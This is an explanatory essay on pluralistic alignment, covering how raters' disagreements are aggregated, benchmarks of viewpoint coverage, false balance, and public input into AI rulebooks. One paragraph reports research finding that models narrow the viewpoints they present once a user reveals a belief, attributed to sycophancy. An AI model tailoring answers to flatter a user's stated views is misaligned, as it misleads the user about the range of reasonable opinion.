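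Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit to design a jury for an imaginary platform. The 16 usable juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original pool of raters, and they changed 14% of the classifications. The choice of raters therefore matters, but the study couldn't show whether the new classifications were better because it had no independent standard of toxicity to compare them with.

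Like other lay panels, a jury of this kind is better suited to judging what readers took the Tribune headline to mean than whether a vaccine killed the doctor. The jurors' votes are also simulated, and the people they represent have never seen the post, so the verdict lacks the legitimacy of a real jury's. A company could also try different juries until it got the answer it wanted. Gordon and colleagues accept that the company makes a value judgment when it chooses a jury, and want that judgment to be explicit. That is an improvement on a majority vote among whoever happened to label the data, but outsiders can object to the choice of jurors only if the company publishes it.

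### Three ways for a model to be pluralistic

A chatbot has more options than a classifier because it can describe a disagreement as well as rule on it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three kinds of pluralism for language models. We can illustrate them with the question of whether women should start breast-cancer screening at 40 or 50, where the evidence supports either answer.

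Under **Overton pluralism**, the model presents every reasonable answer. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions people find acceptable in public debate.) The chatbot would explain the case for 40, the case for 50, and perhaps the case for deciding individually based on family history.

Under **steerable pluralism**, the model answers from a perspective the user specifies. If a woman says she would gladly accept several false alarms to catch a cancer early, the model should suggest starting screening at 40.

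Under **distributional pluralism**, the model gives each answer as often as some population would. If 60% of women in a country prefer 40, the chatbot would recommend 40 in about 60% of its conversations. This is useful to a researcher who wants to try out a survey before paying for it, but a patient who wants advice would get an answer picked by chance. Sorensen and colleagues don't think every kind of pluralism is desirable in every setting.

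The three kinds can conflict. Suppose a user writes, "I think screening is a waste of time. When should I start?" She has revealed a belief but hasn't asked for an answer that assumes it. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports that models cover fewer viewpoints once they know a user's belief, and attributes this to sycophancy. A developer who tests only whether answers change with the user's perspective could mistake sycophancy for steerability.

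### How language models score

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, tested whether people find their own views in a model's answers. They gave each of 1,208 Americans three questions from a set of 60 on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. Participants wrote their own view, voted on statements by other participants, and rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented their view. The researchers then grouped people who had voted alike and counted a group's view as covered if its members rated the answer at least 4 on average.

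A model's score on a question is the share of views that its answer covers. For example, participants' views on gun control fell into six groups, so an answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If the researchers weighted each view by the number of people who held it, the same answer could score 0.66, because 61% of participants held one of the two views and about 5% held the other.

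The models' unweighted scores averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a view as covered when any of the eight models represented it raised the score to only 0.69. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. The test is also hard, because an answer that fairly describes six views spends most of its length on opinions that any given reader rejects, and she may not feel "mostly represented" by it.

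An answer can also seem neutral without being pluralistic. Among seven of the models, those that other raters had judged more neutral tended to cover fewer views on 15 political questions (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but a plausible explanation is that a bland answer can avoid offending either party by leaving out what both think.

*VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,649 health situations and listed the values that bear on each. "Abstain from vaccination", for instance, comes with health, autonomy and the duty to protect others. A program then checked which of these values each model's answer expressed. A small Google model instructed to be pluralistic did best, covering 41% of the values. ChatGPT covered 27% without that instruction and 32% with it. A more elaborate system, in which several specialised models contributed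 to ChatGPT's answer, covered only 18%. These models are now old, but in this test adding an instruction to the prompt worked better than combining models.

Training on human approval seems to make models worse at matching a population's opinions. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with national surveys, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions are identical. One model's distance from American opinion was 0.36 before such training and 0.52 after it, and the distance also rose in nearly all the other comparisons. Shetty and colleagues also found that, on health questions, models without this training tended to match best. This is probably because the training teaches a model to give the answer raters like most rather than to vary its answers as people do.

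Steering is harder to test properly. Shetty and colleagues, and later *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025) and *VISPA* (2026), check whether an answer reflects the value the user asked for, but a model could pass by exaggerating a stereotype. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) therefore recommends comparing the steered answers with what members of the group actually say, including on questions where they agree with everyone else.

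Wu and Bodhwani also show how a good overall match can hide serious errors. Suppose two equal-sized groups answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two groups' percentages still correctly predicts that half of the whole population says yes.

### When majorities contradict each other

A company that has kept every rater's answers may still need to combine them, and this can be impossible to do consistently. Suppose it defines misinformation as content that is both misleading and harmful, and three raters judge a post:

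| | Misleading? | Harmful? | Misinformation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater B | Yes | No | No |
| Rater C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater has applied the definition correctly, but the majority's answers contradict it. Most raters find the post misleading and most find it harmful, yet only one in three thinks it is misinformation. A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. If 60% of a thousand raters find a post misleading, 60% find it harmful and the two judgments are independent, only 36% will think it is both.

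Other rules share this fault with majority voting. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule can guarantee a complete and consistent set of verdicts on linked questions like these if it meets three conditions. The rule must work whatever consistent judgments the raters hold, count all raters equally, and settle every question in the same way, using only the raters' answers to that question.

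The proof for three raters is short. If all raters count equally and every question works the same way, the verdict on a statement can depend only on how many raters accept it. Suppose two are enough. Then the group must hold that the post is misleading and harmful, so it must also call the post misinformation. Only A accepts that last statement, so one rater must be enough too. But C alone holds that the post is not misleading, so the group would also have to accept that, which contradicts its verdict that the post is misleading.

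Suppose instead that two raters aren't enough for the group to accept a claim. The group then can't accept that the post is misleading, so it must accept that the post isn't misleading, which only C believes. One rater is therefore enough, and the group has to call the post misinformation based only on A's judgment while denying that the post is misleading.

So a designer has to give something up, and there are several reasonable choices:

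- **Settling every question in the same way.** The company can take votes on "misleading" and "harmful" and derive the label from the results, which makes this post misinformation. It then has reasons to give the author, who can challenge either one. Or it can take a vote only on the label, which clears the post but leaves the company without an agreed reason.
- **Counting all raters equally.** Ordinary readers could decide whether the post is misleading while doctors decide whether it is harmful. This uses the knowledge that each group has. At the extreme, one rater decides everything, which is a single arbiter.
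- **Always reaching a verdict.** The company can require unanimity, or leave a post alone when the majorities conflict. Community Notes makes a similar choice when it shows no note.
- **Handling every possible combination of judgments.** Majorities stay consistent if raters happen to disagree in a sufficiently orderly way, but the company can't count on this.

For labels, a company can avoid the problem by publishing the two judgments separately and dropping the word "misinformation". But if it removes posts that are both misleading and harmful, it is combining the two judgments again, even if it doesn't use the word.

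Storing each rater's answers together also helps, because the totals for each question don't show how many raters said yes to both. If two raters had said yes to both questions and the third had said no to both, the totals for "misleading" and "harmful" would have been the same as in the table, but two of the three raters would have called the post misinformation.

### Scoring raters without an answer key

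All of this works only if raters say what they think. X scores its volunteers partly by whether their ratings match the final result, which gives them a reason to guess the result instead. Alimohammadi and colleagues model a rater who cares about both honesty and her standing. If she thinks a note deserves 0.8, expects the result to be 0.2 and gives the two aims equal weight, she reports 0.5. They prove that if raters behave like this, X's method will get the helpfulness of at least one note wrong, however many ratings it collects.

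Economists have looked for ways to reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores a rater on how well her answer predicts another rater's. For example, people who privately find a certain kind of post misleading might expect 40% of other raters to say the same, while people who find it acceptable might expect only 10% to call it misleading.

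If the platform simply paid raters for matching each other, someone who found the post misleading would do better to lie. She has a 60% chance of matching if she says "acceptable" and a 40% chance if she is honest. Peer prediction instead converts her answer into a forecast. If she says "misleading", the platform records a forecast of 40% that another rater will say so too, and if she says "acceptable", it records 10%. Her score is 1 minus the square of the forecast's error, so on average she can expect

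honest: 0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.76

lying: 0.4 × (1 − 0.9²) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.1²) = 0.67

She now does better by answering honestly, even though she expects to be in the minority. But this works only if the platform knows the 40% and the 10% in advance, raters believe those figures, and the other raters are honest. If everyone else always says "acceptable", she scores 0.99 by joining them and 0.84 by saying "misleading". The raters would all score higher by colluding than by telling the truth.

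Drazen Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum", published in 2004, removes the need to know the percentages in advance. Each rater gives her own answer and also predicts how the others will answer. An answer then scores well if it is more common than people predicted:

score = log₂ (actual share ÷ average predicted share)

Suppose 30 of 100 raters call a post misleading and predict that 40% of raters will say so. The other 70 call it acceptable and predict that 10% will say "misleading." The geometric mean of these predictions, which Prelec uses, is about 15%. "Misleading" was twice as common as predicted, so everyone who gave that answer scores about 1. "Acceptable" was slightly less common than predicted, at 70% against about 80%, so raters who gave that answer score about −0.2. Raters also gain points for accurate predictions.

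The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who finds a post misleading will expect this opinion to be more common than other people suppose, so she expects the honest answer to score best. The method requires many raters who do not collude and who start from the same background beliefs, so that people with the same opinion make the same predictions. Democrats and Republicans often have very different ideas of what the public thinks, so the assumption of shared background beliefs is least plausible for political posts, where a platform most needs honest dissent.

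Alimohammadi and colleagues take from this research the principle that raters shouldn't be scored against a consensus they help to create, but their method is different. They first run X's model, which already allows for each rater's viewpoint, and measure how far each person's ratings usually fall from its predictions. They then rerun the model, giving more weight to people with smaller errors. A rater whose squared errors are a quarter as large as another's gets four times the weight, even if she always disagrees with the majority. The reweighting reduced the median error in predicting the next week's ratings by 28%, and the mean error by 6%.

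They conclude that platforms should protect raters' independence, especially on controversial subjects, instead of rewarding agreement. The evidence for their method is less complete. Their proof that it works best assumes that raters are already honest, and they leave open whether it would make them so. Somebody who votes strictly along party lines can also be very predictable, and a method that predicts ratings better may be no better at finding accurate notes. Peer prediction and the truth serum have the same limit because they reward sincerity rather than accuracy.

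### False balance

The main objection to keeping disagreement is that some of it is error. Critics have often accused journalists of false balance for giving a fringe view equal time with a well-supported one, and a chatbot that presents every opinion would do the same on a much larger scale. A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would be worse, because if a fifth of the population thought that antibiotics cure colds, it would tell one user in five that they do.

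One situation in the VITAL collection is "donating a kidney when i have only one". Shetty and colleagues compare two answers. The one that scores higher on their measure of coverage mentions access to healthcare, cultural and religious beliefs, and the importance of respecting different perspectives, while the other mostly tells the user to seek medical advice and consider their health. The higher score for pluralism doesn't make the first answer better here, because someone who gives away their only kidney will need dialysis or a transplant to survive, and an answer should make that plain before mentioning culture.

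Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger and limit Overton pluralism to reasonable answers, meaning those with suggestive but inconclusive evidence or those with which "significant swaths of the population would agree". The second criterion is too generous for questions of fact. If a quarter of a country believes that vaccines cause autism, the belief meets this criterion but is still false. Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions, for example on grounds of safety, but somebody has to impose them.

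Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking validity as well as coverage. If people hold four distinct views and a model lists those four plus two that nobody holds, its coverage is 4/4 but its validity is 4/6. The validity check would be useful because *PERSPECTRA* (2026) finds that models overestimate how many viewpoints a discussion contains. But a popular falsehood would pass the check unless whoever draws up the list of valid views has excluded it.

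A model can also give the level of support for each answer, as Sorensen and colleagues propose. It should give expert and public support separately, because they mean different things. "A quarter of the public believes this, and almost no specialists do" is accurate and doesn't treat the two sides as equals. A company also doesn't have to repeat every belief it records. For example, it can record that some raters believe vaccines contain microchips, and use this to decide what to explain, without having its chatbot present the idea as one side of a debate.

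### Separating facts from values

The best reply to the objection is to treat disagreements about facts differently from disagreements about values. On breast-cancer screening, a chatbot can give one account of how many cancers earlier screening finds and how many false alarms it causes, including the uncertainty. It should then set out more than one view of how to weigh the cancers found against the false alarms. People can also agree on how well a vaccine works and still disagree about how far the duty to protect others should limit a person's freedom to refuse it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues applied this distinction when choosing their questions, leaving out those that depended on recalling facts. The low scores therefore aren't evidence that models should give more room to fringe claims.

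Raters can make the same separation if the company asks them separate questions. The two cancer specialists, for example, often disagreed about how risky a post was. The company could have checked the trial if they disagreed about what it found, but if they disagreed about how much risk is acceptable, there may be no error to correct, and averaging their answers would hide a choice somebody has to make.

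This won't settle every case, because many of the words people argue about express thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. If a parent says that a vaccine isn't "safe", it helps to ask how often they think it causes serious side effects and, separately, what rate they would accept. But someone still has to decide which side effects count as serious.

Factual questions can also be open, and people can misjudge which ones are, as Facebook did with the origin of COVID-19. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recall that Western media widely dismissed a laboratory leak as a conspiracy theory for most of 2020. A test of chatbots written that year might have penalised any mention of a laboratory leak as false balance, although by the middle of 2021 it should have penalised answers that omitted the possibility.

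Pluralistic evaluation still requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. But that decision can be narrower than a verdict on every post, and it can come with reasons and a review date. Dissenting ratings stay on record in case they turn out to be right.

False balance is less of a danger for wellbeing, because more of the disagreement is about values. Suppose a lonely user asks her chatbot whether two hours a day with it is too much. She can probably answer the factual question of whether she sees her friends less than she used to. How much that matters is partly up to her, so the chatbot could describe several views and then help her apply her own. A survey in which 70% of people disapproved of spending two hours a day with a chatbot would not settle either question.

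## Settling a definition by a fair procedure

Someone has to decide which views a chatbot will treat as reasonable, and people who disagree with the decision may still accept it if they think it was made fairly. Voters who lose an election don't have to believe the winner was right to accept the result, only that everyone had a vote, the count was honest and there will be another election. A shared definition of misinformation or wellbeing could earn acceptance in the same way. It would apply to everyone, as an arbiter's verdict does, but people could reopen it.

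How much a fair procedure can achieve depends on the question. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls contrasted a criminal trial with a fair bet. Whether the defendant committed the crime doesn't depend on the trial, so even a fair trial can convict an innocent person. A fair bet among willing players has no correct result beforehand, and any division of the money it produces is fair because the bet was fair. Whether a vaccine causes infertility is like the trial, since a good procedure makes people more likely to find the right answer but doesn't determine what that answer is. How a charity should weigh security against independence is closer to the bet, although someone who believes in an objective list of goods would say that this question also has a correct answer.

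### Defining "thriving" with a charity

Turn2us, the British anti-poverty charity, wanted a definition of "thriving" to guide its work with people who had run short of money. Its staff, people who had lived through hardship and researchers including Alexandrova and Fabian wrote one together, a practice called co-production. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing explains that co-production goes further than consultation because the people affected share the decision instead of answering questions that officials have already chosen. The work went as follows:

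1. About 1,550 of the charity's users answered a survey on what thriving meant to them. They put a sense of purpose first, then freedom from anxiety, then satisfaction with life overall. Being in a good mood mattered much less.
2. A working group of four people with experience of hardship, five staff and three academics interviewed one another. Two researchers separately sorted the transcripts into themes, and the group debated these until it agreed on a draft.
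3. The group took the draft to the charity's board and then to a half-day workshop with ten or so newcomers who had also experienced hardship. The organisers looked mainly for people whom the working group lacked, such as recent migrants. Most of their suggestions were about wording.
4. The charity published the final version and asked its newsletter readers whether they agreed with it.

The group described thriving as a tree. The roots and soil are what a person needs first, such as a secure home, health, time to plan and freedom from discrimination. The trunk and branches are the process of finding out what sort of life suits them. The leaves and flowers are signs that it is going well, including supportive relationships, independence and being at peace with oneself. No standard academic theory of wellbeing combines all these elements.

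Interviewees hardly mentioned life satisfaction, although survey respondents had ranked it third when they saw it on a list. One interviewee said she would have called herself satisfied while living with an abusive husband. Philosophers who discuss adaptive preferences also object that satisfaction scores can misrepresent a person's life, but she was better placed than they are to say so about her own.

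There is little evidence that the charity's other users accepted the definition. The newsletter reaches about 5,000 people, and 17 answered the final survey. Their average agreement with the definition was 4.06 out of 5, but anyone who disliked it had little reason to study a report and reply. The charity also recruited participants from a list of people interested in such projects, and could remove anyone from the list for being dismissive or domineering. This probably improved the meetings, but it gave the charity some control over who was there to object.

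The project has also produced a definition but no tested way to measure it. Participants thought the usual questionnaires were too long for someone who urgently needs money, and the charity had found that its help barely changed life satisfaction scores. One promising replacement is to ask people whether they have the time, space and resources to plan for the future.

Letting lay people help design measures could make the measures technically worse. In health research, patients sometimes say that an ability is crucial to their quality of life, and statisticians later drop the question about it because the answers have the wrong statistical properties. Alexandrova and Fabian would give patients a say at that stage too, and accept some compromises as a result. This seems right if the question covers something people mean by quality of life, because a scale without it would be more reliable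 but less valid. It would be a mistake if the answers were mostly random.

### Wikipedia's rule of verifiability

Wikipedia's volunteers have to agree on a single text about vaccines, wars and politicians. They manage this partly by arguing about whether a claim is verifiable, which is a narrower question than whether it is true. Under the verifiability rule, an article may include a claim only if readers can check that a reliable published source supports it. Whoever wants the claim included has to supply the source, however certain they are that the claim is true.

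A Wikipedia editor writing about the doctor who died after his vaccination could cite a newspaper to report that he died and that the authorities were investigating. To add that the vaccine killed him, she would need a much stronger source, because for medical claims Wikipedia prefers reviews of research and guidance from major health bodies to news reports. Where good sources disagree, the article should describe each view in proportion to its support in those sources. This rule guards fairly effectively against false balance.

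If one Wikipedia editor reverses another's change, the two should discuss it on the article's talk page. They can ask a third editor for an opinion or invite comments from everyone, usually for 30 days. An editor who took no part may then sum up the discussion, weighing the arguments by Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. An elected Arbitration Committee can ban people who behave badly, but it generally doesn't rule on what an article should say. Anyone can raise the question again later.

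But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable. Wikipedia keeps a list of the publications its editors argue about most, with ratings from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated". In February 2017, after about a month of discussion, editors of the English edition decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* as a source in most cases. A true fact that only low-rated publications report will probably stay out of the encyclopedia. Subjects that few publishers cover are also covered poorly there. And when respected newspapers share a mistake, as they did about Iraq's weapons, an encyclopedia that follows them will repeat it.

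The editors who rate sources still have much less power than a minister in Singapore. The list links to the discussions behind each rating, anyone can challenge a rating, and the *Daily Mail* can keep publishing what it likes. A more serious weakness is that whoever takes part makes the decisions, and the people with the time and patience to master Wikipedia's rules are mostly men. A platform would also find the method hard to copy, because it has to decide what to do with a post as soon as it appears, whereas Wikipedia can leave a disputed sentence out for a month.

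### Rules that AI developers write themselves

The largest AI developers write most of their own rules. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that explains how its Claude models should behave and why. It sets a stricter standard of honesty than most people keep, ruling out even white lies. Claude should also give weight to users' long-term flourishing. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that users would endorse on reflection, and wants Claude to offer emotional support while taking an interest in whether the person has support elsewhere.

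OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which introduced the October 2026 version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. The Spec's five main values are now faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is unsure of, while supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that GPT shouldn't shape its answers to please people. If a user asks for a one-sided argument, GPT may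 write one, but otherwise it should be objective.

The new Spec also warns against paternalism, in a passage Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* about a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can mention that he might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what he would decide on reflection as a decision he has already made.

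Both sets of rules would let a chatbot ask the lonely user whether two hours a day is what she wants. They give weight to what she would want on reflection, so they lean towards an informed-desire theory of wellbeing. However, Anthropic's concern for long-term flourishing and support from other people sounds more like an objective-list theory. Neither set determines how often the chatbot should ask, or what it should do if she says yes every time.

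Publishing the rules lets outsiders find gaps in them. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so don't show what the model should do in hard cases. The complaint is serious because nearly everyone wants a chatbot to be honest and caring, so a definition is most needed when those values conflict. Publishing the rules also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

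Anthropic and OpenAI still make the value judgment themselves. Anthropic took comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has invited the public to say where they disagree with the new Spec. But Anthropic decides what goes into its constitution, and OpenAI writes the Spec and sets limits that neither developers nor users can remove.

### Asking the public

Both companies have also tried asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI should follow. Participants voted on short statements and could add their own. They fell into two groups based on their votes, and the organisers kept statements that both groups supported, much as Community Notes does with notes. This excluded a statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above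 collective welfare.

The resulting constitution shared about half its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. Anthropic trained a model on each. The two models did equally well on tests of mathematics and language, and the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. But the exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, about respect for disability rights.

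OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) starts from the view that no single person or organisation should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 requests to a chatbot and ranked four possible answers to each. A language model then ranked the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement with the model was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lowest on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

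The 80% figure is weaker evidence of support for the Spec than it seems. As OpenAI points out, developers had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so its rankings may have matched people's partly because of that training. OpenAI could check this by having the model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement fell only to 75%, the Spec's wording would explain very little of the agreement.

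OpenAI's staff and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals, and the company decided which ones to adopt in an internal review. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified that GPT may write political content for a broad audience. It kept its restrictions on political content tailored to particular people, even though many participants wanted to relax them. It also put off a decision on whether to allow erotica for consenting adults, although participants supported allowing it.

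### Who designs the procedure

Whoever organises such an exercise has a lot of influence before anyone votes. OpenAI chose the requests and generated the answers, and participants had to read English. People who seldom use the internet are also hard to recruit, as OpenAI found in an earlier programme that funded experiments in public input. The organiser's choice of question can also determine which rule is adopted. For example, most people might agree that a chatbot should encourage a lonely user to see her friends, and also that it shouldn't comment on anyone's social life unless they ask.

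Summarising the answers gives the organiser further influence. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes what OpenAI did with its participants' criteria for good answers. The full collection keeps about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, including ones that conflict. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria for each request, chosen mainly by average rating. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted the answer to leave out moral and religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or the drawbacks for women. The short version includes criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality, but leaves out both the objection to commentary and the request for Islamic context.

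Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short version often reflects the dominant views among participants. The two versions score answers almost identically, which suggests little is lost on average. But an average can't show whether the few people who cared about the Islamic context lost what they had asked for.

One remedy is to let participants choose the questions. A transcript from PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, describes an exercise with OpenAI in which 1,000 Americans helped set the agenda for an online forum. Somebody still had to choose those 1,000 people and the software that collected their priorities. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. A vote can't decide who may take part in it, because somebody has to settle that first. An earlier procedure could make each of these choices, but somebody would have to design that procedure and choose its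 participants too.

A procedure can be fair even though someone designed it, as long as the designer can't easily control the result. Outsiders can test this by repeating the exercise with another sample of participants, another wording or another voting rule. If the definition stays much the same, it matters little who designed the procedure. If it changes, the designer made the decision and the participants provided a justification for it.

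### When the majority is wrong

A fair vote can still produce a false answer. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how a majority's accuracy depends on how accurate its members are. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each person's chance falls to 40%, that figure drops to about 2%. So voting makes a wrong answer more likely on questions where most people share a misconception, and those are among the questions for which a platform most needs a definition of misinformation.

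One solution is to ask the public only about values. People could decide how strong the evidence against a claim has to be before a platform labels it, and how much harm justifies removal, while specialists judge the evidence on each claim. Citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected group hears from experts before making recommendations, divide the work in roughly this way. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing suggests using them where co-production would take too long. The division won't be perfect, because someone has to choose the experts.

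Majorities can also treat a minority badly on questions of value. In one of the experiments OpenAI funded, every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. Majority voting gave them rules they strongly opposed. Several teams therefore looked for policies with support across political divides, but where none exists, the company has to use another rule or keep its present one.

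### Cost and speed

The Turn2us project paid participants with experience of hardship £11 an hour and produced one definition for one charity. That definition wouldn't suit a chatbot, because users who are lonely but financially secure have different needs. To work at a larger scale, Alexandrova and Fabian propose starting small and combining the results. Charities that deal with debt, housing and addiction could each define thriving with their own users, then agree on a more general version. An AI company could do the same with separate groups of students, people with a serious illness and people who use a chatbot as a companion. The general version would be vaguer, so the company would still need each group's definition to guide particular products.

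There may not be enough time for any of this when a disputed claim is about current events. Facebook's rule against calling the coronavirus man-made lasted 107 days, and a 30-day discussion like Wikipedia's would have taken more than a quarter of that time. A platform can save time by settling the general standard in advance, so that moderators only have to apply it. For example, the standard could be that the platform won't remove a claim while qualified scientists are still investigating it.

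### Consultation without power

Alexandrova and Fabian warn that public participation can turn into box-ticking, or into public relations for its organisers. A simple test is to ask what would have happened if participants had rejected the organisers' view. At Turn2us, the organisers planned to restart the working group's process if the workshop was overwhelmingly negative. OpenAI made no such commitment. In its report on the exercise, OpenAI said that public input is less likely to change its most basic rules, and it didn't take the final proposals back to participants for approval.

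OpenAI had a reason for overruling people on tailored political content. Participants compared answers to one request at a time, and nobody had asked them to consider a campaign using the same permission to write millions of personalised messages. The company will also get much of the blame for any harm, so it can reasonably want a veto. But it could have explained the risk of mass persuasion to the same people and asked them again. Either they would have changed their minds and supported the rule, or OpenAI would have had to openly overrule people who understood the risk.

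A company can also give up part of its control. Meta has agreed to follow the Oversight Board's decisions about individual posts, but it treats the Board's policy advice as non-binding. An AI company could similarly promise to adopt any change to its wellbeing rules that two-thirds of a citizens' assembly supports, unless the change would violate the law or a safety limit the company had published beforehand.

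### Keeping a definition open to challenge

Even a well-designed procedure will make mistakes, so people need ways to correct them. Yee wants people to have a say over definitions, but an appeal gives them one only if it reaches someone who can change the rule. Otherwise users can challenge how a moderator applied the definition but not the definition itself. Published reasons help because they give users something specific to dispute. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts, which is a good start, but the company decides when to use that process.

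An expiry date would reduce that discretion. Suppose Facebook's rule on the origin of the virus had lapsed after 60 days unless the company renewed it with reasons. The company would have had to defend the rule on 9 April 2021, seven weeks before dropping it. It might well have renewed the rule, since the scientists' letter calling for an investigation didn't appear until May, but critics would have had a date to prepare for and a statement to answer. Expiry dates would be a nuisance for rules that nobody disputes, such as a ban on selling bleach as medicine, so they make most sense for rules about claims that experts are still investigating.

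Measures can stay open to argument too. *Between Thickness and Comparability*, a 2026 conference paper, draws on the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who argues that policy indicators shouldn't restrict public debate about values on which people persistently disagree. The paper criticises the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by average answers to the ladder question. That single number makes countries easy to compare but doesn't show what people had in mind when they chose a rung. The paper proposes adding a few explicit dimensions of wellbeing and displaying them side by side, even though this would complicate the rankings.

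A chatbot company could do the same by publishing separate figures for its users' mood, sleep and time with friends instead of one wellbeing score. A contented recluse could then object that time with friends shouldn't count for him, or a parent that it should count for more. With a single score, neither would know how much weight the company gave that time. The company would still have to choose between a version of its chatbot that improves people's mood and one that leaves them more time for their friends, but the separate figures would show what it gave up.
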